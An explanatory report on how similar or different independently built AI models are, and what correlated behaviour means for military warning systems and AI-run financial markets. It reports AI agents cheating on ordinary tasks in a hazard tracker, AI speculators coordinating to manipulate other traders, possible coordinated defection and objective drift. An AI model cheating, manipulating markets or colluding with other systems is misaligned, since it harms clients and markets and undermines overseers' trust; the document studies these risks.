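AI now also helps armed forces choose what to attack. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) lists Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and Palantir's MetaConstellation among the tools forces have used for precision targeting in active conflicts. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that people still approve the targets AI suggests, but often trust the machine a great deal in doing so. American policy calls for "appropriate human judgment" over the use of such weapons, a vague standard. Many senior American officers say they want a human "in the loop", but Scharre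 says this is not official policy.

Some weapons can operate with more autonomy than their users usually allow. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated modes for engaging targets. But Scharre said that in the war in Ukraine, where both sides had tens of thousands of drones at the front, people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate with one another.

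By the end of 2025, armed forces had delegated some defensive fire and much of the work of finding targets to machines, but there is little public evidence that they had let opposing AI systems escalate against each other without human approval. They may have delegated more during 2026, as AI systems became much more capable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but that the speed of machines could already be making people more likely to choose war.

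Physical distance still slows some of these reactions. A missile takes time to arrive, so a government can sometimes wait for better evidence even after its computers have produced an assessment. Cyberattacks allow much less time, and opposing AI systems could exchange many of them before anyone noticed. If one accidentally spread into a nuclear-armed state's warning network, the state might mistake it for preparation for a first strike.

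## How different independently built AI systems are

People disagree about whether separate developers are likely to produce differing AI systems that might fight each other or similar ones that might fail together. Researchers have begun to test this by asking many models the same questions and comparing their answers. Models from different companies make many of the same factual mistakes but differ a good deal in how readily they recommend nuclear threats.

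### Shared mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both answer correctly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. They used data from two public leaderboards. Stanford University's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and one run by the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032.

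When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

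Models from the same developer agreed slightly more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where expected agreement rose from 60% to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A state that bought a second warning system from a different company might therefore get less protection than it expected, especially if both systems were among the best available.

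Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. If 20 employers each interviewed a quarter of applicants, chosen independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If each employer instead used a different model to pick its top quarter, about 20% would get none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so the models weren't necessarily wrong to reject them. But the result resembles the harm that Kleinberg and Raghavan predicted when employers all buy the same algorithm, even though these employers would be using different ones.

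Shared mistakes also make AI systems less reliable at checking one another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Forecasting is closer to what an early-warning system does. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, but removing the 154 questions where this seemed most likely left the average at 0.78.

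Averaging several forecasts normally cancels out some of the error, but it helps less when the errors are this similar. If k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as reliable as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasters. With r at 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about 1.3. Adding more models would never raise the figure above 1.3.

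Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If three perfect forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and it lands heads, all three have the same error, although none made a mistake. But some of the models' shared error was probably avoidable, since the Metaculus community's average squared error was about half that of the best model. The community had an advantage, though, because it could follow the news while a question was open.

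All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If warning systems had the same tendency when asked whether an attack was under way, they would all lean towards false alarms. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar feedback training and similar architectures may explain the shared errors. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had shown a similar pattern of bias across five subject areas, so the models may have picked up their biases from human writing, though five areas are too few to be confident of this. If they did, an officer who checks a machine's warning may be inclined to make the same mistake.

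### How much agreement is too much

Researchers have to assume how much independent models would agree before they can judge whether models agree too much. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this assumption can determine the answer. Two of the three helped establish the concern about monoculture, Garg through his work on the study of correlated errors and Raghavan through his work on the original monoculture result.

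A common baseline for comparing two models uses only their accuracy. If the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two warning systems that each classify 70% of signals correctly, this is 58%.

Now suppose half the signals are easy and half are hard. Each system reads 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly, which still averages 70%. On any given signal, the systems' errors are independent. The table compares the two cases.

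| | All signals equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each system | 70% | 70% |
| Two systems are both right or both wrong | 58% | 70.5% |
| Two systems are both wrong | 9% | 15% |
| Ten systems are all wrong | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 790 |

An analyst who observed 70.5% agreement and assumed that all signals were equally hard would find 12.5 percentage points of suspicious similarity, even though differences in difficulty would fully explain it.

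Jo and colleagues corrected the leaderboard data in this way. They estimated each question's difficulty from how the models performed on it, then looked for agreement that difficulty and ability couldn't explain. Most of the apparent similarity on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. The similarity on Hugging Face also shrank.

Similar models can look unrelated when they are compared only with one another. If most of them get a question wrong, the question looks difficult, but they may have got it wrong because they are alike. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they seemed almost unrelated. Their similarity became visible only after the researchers added other companies' models, which succeeded and failed on different questions. The same thing happened with 40 simple programs that predicted people's incomes. All 40 used the same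 method, yet they looked independent until programs that used other methods were added to the comparison.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing a baseline for theoretical reasons and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. They could not tell whether the Helm models were truly alike. They concluded that some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models was real, because the models grouped more by developer and model family than by skill.

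The dispute matters more for finding the cause of joint failure than for estimating its risk. All ten systems fail together more than 200 times as often in the right-hand column of the table as in the left-hand column, whether or not we call this monoculture. The cause affects the remedy. If a signal is ambiguous to everyone, another developer's system won't help much, but better radar might. If the systems share a gap in their training data, different data could fix it.

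Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse such gaps mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Suppose one signal in 1,000 comes from an unusual research rocket, and ten developers all train their systems on the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that none of the examples shows this rocket, in which case all ten systems may misread it. If each developer collected its own 1,000 examples, the chance that all ten sets lacked the rocket would be about 1 in 22,000.

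Other errors come from randomness within the learning method, so one program can get a case right while another trained on the same data gets it wrong. Cohen and colleagues show that when errors are of this kind, training several programs on the same data can make it much less likely that they all fail together, but this helps little when the errors come from the data itself.

### Values and default answers

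Factual mistakes are weak evidence about whether the systems have different goals. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in values by generating more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a new computer system will halve costs. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving the company sound advice.

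Researchers tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on requests that deliberately posed difficult choices. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000. Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's put more weight on efficiency. Five OpenAI models also differed strongly from one another on more than 26,000 requests, even though the company publishes one set of rules for all of them. The models probably disagree much less often in ordinary use.

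In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice dilemmas whose options each expressed a different value, such as security, tradition or kindness. They calculated how often each of ten American and Chinese models chose each value. The models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

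Two models can have identical profiles and still disagree constantly. If one chooses security over kindness in every odd-numbered dilemma and the other in every even-numbered one, each chooses security half the time, but they never make the same choice. The people also answered only about 110 questions each, while most of the models answered 15,000, so chance alone would make the people's profiles look more varied. The two studies are therefore compatible, since models may have similar priorities on average but apply them differently in particular cases, such as a crisis.

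*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Most of the models it covers give more weight to care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than people do, but the exact balance differs systematically between developers' models.

AI models often give the same answer when little depends on the choice. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one example from each of 95 categories and to pick any word. In 28 of these 96 cases, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare.

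Separately built models that give the same default answers might recognise the same stopping points in a war more easily than people would, which could help them keep it limited. Shared defaults could also help them time a coordinated defection. The answers models give when naming trees are very weak evidence for either possibility, but researchers could test models directly on tasks where they succeed by making the same choice.

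### Willingness to escalate

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models differ in aggression. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the AI company Scale AI, tested four American models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3).

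Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concerned arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether one's own state should acquire them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the decision-maker represented and adding sentences that changed the framing. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses in total.

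In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. ERNIE recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8% of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM did in 23%, the highest. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

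Jensen and colleagues then tested whether each of the 28 possible pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain.

| Subject | Pairs that differed, out of 28 | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 27 | 43% |
| Arms control | 10 | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | 5 | 63% |
| Proliferation | 0 | 99% |

Differences between models were larger in the escalation scenarios than on other subjects. They were also easier to detect, because there were three times as many escalation scenarios as scenarios on any other subject. On proliferation, nearly every answer from every model opposed acquiring nuclear weapons.

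A model's behaviour on one subject did not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini recommended against escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Nationality explained little of the variation, since GLM, DeepSeek and ERNIE are all Chinese, yet GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE chose them least often.

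Separately built models can therefore share factual errors and still differ in how willing they are to escalate. These findings come from different models and different kinds of test, and nobody has shown both in the same group of systems. If both hold for future warning systems, ten systems might all mistake the same research rocket for a missile. Whether anyone attacked would then depend on the most aggressive system.

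### When copies disagree

Copies of one model don't always act alike either. When models were given each escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched on only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts (42% for DeepSeek), the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, and ten states consult separate copies of it in the same crisis. The chance that at least one copy recommends the threat is 89%, and the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 10 million. The earlier comparison of independent and identical errors assumed that copies always make the same choice. In this example, the copies choose independently, but each has the same 20% chance of recommending the threat.

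The variation comes largely from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which allows considerable variation. They also shuffled the options before each run, but the order had only a small effect on the escalation answers. Operators can lower the temperature to make answers more repeatable, but repeatable answers aren't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

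Randomness can be useful if an operator consults several copies before acting. If each run has the same 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat, the chance that at least three of five runs recommend one is about 6%. This helps only with errors that vary from run to run, not with those that come from shared training data.

Copies could also give quite different advice about the same event, even without randomness, because they serve different states. The eight models chose nuclear options in an average of 31% of their answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller set of responses that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

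Wording had a smaller effect. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a possible strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points, and GPT's and GLM's by about 4 points each. The other five models showed no significant change.

Advice may also be least stable when war looks most attractive. In *The Prompt War* (2025), a model scored the case for various military interventions 100 times for each version of a scenario. The scores were higher when victory was likely and the public supported the war, but they also varied more from run to run.

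### What multiple-choice answers leave out

A model that has to pick from a list can't ask for another radar reading, consult an ally or send a private message to the other side, though a sensible adviser might suggest these first. Jensen and colleagues checked how much this mattered by adding a "none of the above" option to a sample of their prompts. The models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others. Most of their alternatives resembled one of the listed options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

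The two-option format weakened the arms control results most. In the sample, models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate about 70% of the time in the main test, but they may have refused in some of those cases because the format didn't allow conditional offers.

The benchmark also has no correct answers and no human comparison, so it can show that GLM is more forceful than ERNIE but not which of them gives better advice. Each question stands alone and no opponent responds to the model's choice, so the test can't detect a cascade or a pre-emptive strike. A model that recommends a nuclear threat to an imaginary government might behave differently with real instructions, classified documents and control of a weapon.

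Even the kind of question can change which values a model appears to hold. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the values in models' questionnaire answers correlated at only about 0.3 with the values they chose in the dilemmas, compared with about 0.4 for people. A developer that asks its system whether it values peace will learn rather little about what the system would advise in a crisis, and even less about what it would do.

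Some tests measure actions, including Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so one of the widest gaps is between two models from the same company. These gaps are far wider than the differences in nuclear advice, though cheating on a task is very different from starting a war.

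## What automated markets show about sudden joint moves

Financial markets can show what happens when many automated systems respond to one another, which tests of one model at a time can't. Programs with different owners and purposes have traded against one another for decades, and exchanges keep such detailed records that researchers can reconstruct a crash second by second.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

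At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described the sale in a joint report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

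This rule made the program sell faster when others traded faster. The market had averaged about 99 contracts a second over the previous three days, and at that pace the sale would have taken well over two hours, but it took 19 minutes. High volume doesn't always mean that anyone wants to keep what they buy. If two fast firms pass the same 100 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 1,000 contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling 90 more.

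High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at very high speed, bought some of the contracts. Long-term investors bought others, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

None of the fast firms wanted to hold many contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts that did 29% of that day's E-mini trading but never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. Slower firms that also bought to resell held at most 1,500. While the price was falling, large sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term investors bought.

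Buyers had been withdrawing all day. In an October 2010 speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the joint report, said that standing orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. Only 15,000 were left by 2.40, and roughly 1,000 about four minutes later. Orders close to the current price had held steady, so the market still looked healthy to anyone who watched only those.

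In the last moments of the fall, the high-frequency traders rapidly sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price dropped further. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard halts trading when stop orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a certain level, are about to set one another off and push the price too far. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no order could go through. An auction then set a new opening price.

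The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3.08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the fall. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts on the way down, and it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself, because the price rose despite the selling once buyers had returned. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the five-second halt with bringing them back. CME had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its explanation.

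The halt covered only the E-mini. The most extreme prices came in individual shares, many of them after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2.40 and 3.00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40, and some shares sold for a penny. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman was struck that nobody in the market had put up $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount. The shares rose by more than a quarter over the next five minutes.

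SEC staff spent the summer asking trading firms why they had stopped buying. Most had reached their own limits on risk or losses, or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on faulty data was unsafe, and many firms didn't want to trade at those prices even if they were real. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it left the remaining sellers with almost nobody to sell to. Many firms also had their own automatic pauses, which started at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see.

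The SEC then approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in any share that moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

### The dispute over the cause

Chilton (2010), writing as a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit." He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon and then the large automated sale. Others have given more weight to particular causes. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund's program had never placed orders that would sell immediately at the best price on offer, which would make it an unlikely trigger. But Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that about half its orders were of this kind. They suspected that the usual link between the prices of futures and shares had broken down. In 2015, American prosecutors charged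 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel.

People also disagree about the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. An early version of the Kirilenko study (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Berman rejected both the claim that they had forced the market down and the claim that they had steadied it. The traders took about as many orders from the stock market as they supplied, and they sold as it fell.

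According to the final version of the study, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell on the three quiet days before the crash. They were often quick enough to take the last contracts available at the old price. They normally bought 34% of the contracts sold at the asking price, but 58% of the last 100 before a price rise. They traded in much the same way on 6 May, and Kirilenko and colleagues found almost no sign that the relationship between their trades and the price changed while the price was falling.

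So the crash could happen without these programs malfunctioning. A firm that tested one of them on an ordinary day would have seen roughly the same behaviour as in the crash, but with quite different results. The mutual fund's program also did what its owner had set it up to do. The accounts differ mainly over what started the fall, and none of them depends on the traders having agreed on what American companies were worth.

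### The fund losses of August 2007

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites research by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo on quantitative funds, which choose shares by formula. In August 2007, many of these funds got into trouble because they held similar positions and sold them at the same time. The usual explanation is that at least one large fund had to raise cash and sold first.

A simplified example shows why one sale could hurt so many funds. Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same shares, bought with $100 million of their own money and $900 million of loans. One fund sells, for reasons of its own, and the price falls by 2%. Each of the other nine now has shares worth $980 million and $80 million of its own money left. If its lenders allow it to hold shares worth no more than ten times its own money, it must sell $180 million of shares to get down to $800 million.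 Together the nine sell $1.62 billion, more than the first fund ever owned, and the price falls again.

This is a cascade, but it depends on a common weakness, which is that the funds hold the same shares. Each sale lowers the price for everyone who holds them, so the cascade can spread even if the funds use different software and don't watch one another. Buying AI systems from ten different developers would not have protected the funds if all ten systems had picked those shares. In the flash crash, by contrast, a hedger, arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders had different aims, and the trouble came from how their programs responded to one another.

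### A model of AI-managed savings

Both kinds of trouble could return if many people let AI systems manage their savings. People have already begun to ask AI for advice. *Machine Spirits*, a 2026 study of AI agents in asset markets, cites a bank's survey in which 56% of British adults said they had used AI to help with their money in the past year.

Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulation in which each client has an AI agent that runs on one of a few providers' models. The agent forms a view of the stocks of 20 large American companies. Part of this view is common to all models, part is specific to the provider and part is specific to the client. When the client asks for advice, the agent updates its plan for the portfolio. Clients ask more often after large price moves.

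The agents also apply risk rules every day, even if the client hasn't asked for anything. Half of them reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. They trade immediately, and their trades move prices, which can trigger more of the rules.

Kohli took stock returns from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022, and providers' market shares from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Based on earlier research, he assumed that about 48% of the variation in models' views is common to all providers. The views of any two clients' agents then have a correlation of about 0.49. By the formula used earlier for forecasters, even millions of such agents are equivalent to only about two independent investors. An unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise this to only 3.5.

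His main measure of fragility is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down in a five-day period so bad that only 1% are worse. This fall is 0.6% of the market's value when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% when they manage 5% and 2.2% when they manage 15%. The next table shows how various changes affect the fall when agents manage 5%.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the size of the fall |
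|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Much more personal advice | 6% larger |
| Large random differences between agents' views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the agents' combined trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | 52% smaller |
| The previous three changes together | 63% smaller |

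Differing views do little to prevent sudden joint selling because most views are about which shares are better than others. An agent that comes to prefer Apple to Ford sells Ford and buys Apple, which moves both prices but hardly affects the market as a whole. A risk rule, however, makes an agent cut back on all its shares at once. When thousands of agents follow the same rule with the same settings, many of them cut back on the same day, even if they all disagree about which shares are better.

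The best remedy depends on which rule the agents use. If they all use the volatility rule, giving them different settings reduces the fall by 65%, and slower trading reduces it by 19%. If they all use the loss rule, slower trading reduces it by 34%, while different settings have no clear effect. Clients' losses already reach the limit at different times because some hold more shares than others. When Kohli combined the remedies, they had no measurable cost to clients.

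Speed made some difference by itself. Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. These ratios are rough because each is an average of only three simulations and the one for a 5% market share has a margin of error of 0.79.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. In the 2020 crash, the agents deepened a 40% fall by nearly 9 percentage points. In the slower 2008 crisis, they slightly reduced the fall because they had sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point. Automatic selling seems to do the most harm when a crisis is too fast for the sellers to change course.

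### When shared views matter after all

Kohli's finding about views depends on the assumption that views mostly move money from one share to another. If a model's views of every company turned negative at once, its clients' agents would all try to sell. He tested a similar case by giving the agents false bad news for five days, as a faulty data feed or a hacked source might.

When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% with one dominant provider and by about 1.3% with ten equal ones. When it reached only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. Having ten providers protects the market well against a fault in one of them but not against a mistake they all make. It also creates ten chances of a fault, so we would expect smaller but more frequent shocks. Ten independent warning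 systems would similarly produce more false alarms but fewer joint ones.

Spreading out trades, varying the risk rules and capping the agents' combined trading reduced the fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, even when every provider received the false news.

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) presents another model, with a more worrying conclusion about similarity. In it, AI traders become dangerous when they represent the state of the market in sufficiently similar ways, even if they are not identical. They notice and overlook the same things, which may have no visible effect until a crisis, when their forecasts all go wrong together. In this model, diversity stabilises markets, which may not be able to do without it.

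The two models disagree largely because agents in one sell in response to their forecasts, while agents in the other sell mainly because of their risk rules. Real AI traders would probably do both. Using different AI models doesn't seem to be enough to prevent joint selling if the rules are the same, but it may still help. Kohli recommends more diverse models to reduce crowding in individual shares, but in his simulations ten equal providers reduced it by only 1% to 5%, while more personal advice reduced it by 10% to 15%.

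Kohli's model has other limits. Its agents are equations, not language models. Nobody in his market tries to profit by buying what the agents are selling, which could soften a crash, or by selling just before they do, which could deepen one. He also has no data on real agents' trades to check the results against, because AI systems don't yet manage much money on their own.

He does suggest what regulators should measure. He built an index from three quantities: how much the agents' combined trading varies from day to day, how volatile the market is, and how strongly trades move prices. He calculated it for the first half of each of 240 varied simulations and used it to forecast the falls in the second half. In the 80 simulations he had set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in the size of the falls. The concentration of providers explained none of it, so counting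 the AI companies that serve the market would not have helped a regulator predict how large the falls would be. The index may do worse in a real market, because the same simulator produced both the index and the test. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) similarly argues, without a simulation, that the risk to the system depends less on how able each model is than on how firms connect agents to markets and to one another.

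### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Traders herd when they copy others instead of relying on their own information. If nine people have bought a share before you, you may buy it too, even though you think it is overpriced based on your own research. Hansen and Lee (2025) reran classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had, so they herded less. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd, since copying better-informed traders is sometimes the most profitable choice.

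Less herding doesn't guarantee less joint movement. A hundred agents that ignore one another will still sell together if they all draw the same conclusion from the same price chart. Some evidence suggests that they would draw the same conclusion. Kohli cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that language models' forecasts of share returns extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people's forecasts do. Market sentiment readings from two leading models also had a correlation of 0.78.

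*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied AI agents in simulated markets that can develop bubbles. It compared twenty features of the agents' written reasoning during bubbles and at other times. One feature that stood out during bubbles was feedback trading, which means buying because the price has risen or selling because it has fallen. Changing the agents' prompts changed how the market behaved, so a company that gives every client's agent the same prompt could create a common habit among agents that run on different models.

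Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, who find that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate feedback traders, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Suppose several speculators know that a share is worth $100. They buy until the price reaches $105, feedback traders see the rise and push it to $115, and the speculators sell. The feedback traders then sell because the price is falling. The speculators all have correct information, but they destabilize the price by planning around other traders' predictable reactions.

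This possibility makes differences between AI systems look less protective. Well-informed speculators can deliberately lead feedback traders into a bubble only in a market that contains both. Capable systems may also be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, like the pricing agents described earlier.

In April 2026, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was running simulations of AI risks, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank was responding to the committee's accusation that it had chosen to wait and see.

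That June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden went further in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from those their owners had set. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly.

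The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to identify which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that people could realistically approve everything agents do. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw her remarks as a possible change of policy, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

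### How much of this applies to war

E-mini futures trade on a single exchange, which could halt all trading in them at once. American shares trade in many places, and in 2010 nobody halted trading in all of them together. That afternoon, the futures recovered after a five-second halt, while hundreds of shares went on to trade at absurd prices. This difference is probably the best evidence of how much it helps to have an authority that can halt all trading. Opposing armed forces have no authority that can stop them all, so they are in a much worse position than the stock market was.

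Much of the damage from a market crash is also reversible, unlike the deaths from a missile strike. After the crash, exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades, and most prices had returned to normal within about half an hour. Deaths from a strike give the other side a new reason to fight, even if both governments soon discover that the launch was a mistake.

Markets have another source of stability. When a share falls too far, anyone who notices can make money by buying it, and the purchase helps to stop the fall. Buyers were slow to do this with Procter & Gamble, but they still did it within minutes. Wars offer no comparable reward to an outsider who steps in to absorb the next attack. Mediators can help, but they need both sides to listen, and diplomacy is slow.

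Some remedies could do harm if armed forces copied them. One of Kohli's most effective changes was to give agents different settings, so that they didn't all sell on the same day. This works because one agent's sale does little damage. If ten states gave their warning systems different thresholds for launching an attack, the war would begin when the most sensitive system reached its threshold.

Trading firms that stopped because they didn't trust their data made the 2010 crash worse by removing buyers. An armed force that stops for the same reason will usually make a crisis calmer. A government can therefore gain something from an automatic pause on its own side without waiting for the enemy to agree, though it will worry that the enemy might take advantage.

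Of the lessons from markets, the one about reaction rules applies best to military systems. The mutual fund's program became dangerous because it sold faster whenever others traded faster, with no upper limit. A military system would have the same flaw if it were told to match the number of aircraft the other side launched. Two such systems could launch every aircraft on both sides after one misread training flight, and it would make little difference which companies had built them or how much each valued peace. A government could remove the flaw by capping how many aircraft the system may launch in an hour without a person's approval. The cap would slow the response to a real attack, just as slower selling can increase an investor's losses. But for steps that only prepare for a fight, such as moving aircraft or raising an alert, an hour's delay may be acceptable because it gives the government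 a chance to find out that the flight was a training exercise.

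## What AI systems do when they face each other in simulated crises

Researchers have no real crisis between opposing military AI systems to study, so they run wargames in which language models play the leaders of rival states and respond to each other over many turns. In one tournament, nearly every game escalated to the level of nuclear use. It is much less clear whether differences between the models caused this escalation.

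### Eight copies of one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early wargame played by language models. Eight fictional nations shared a world for 14 simulated days, and one model played all eight in each game. Some nations wanted to overturn the existing world order and others to keep it. Every day, each nation chose from a list of 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences.

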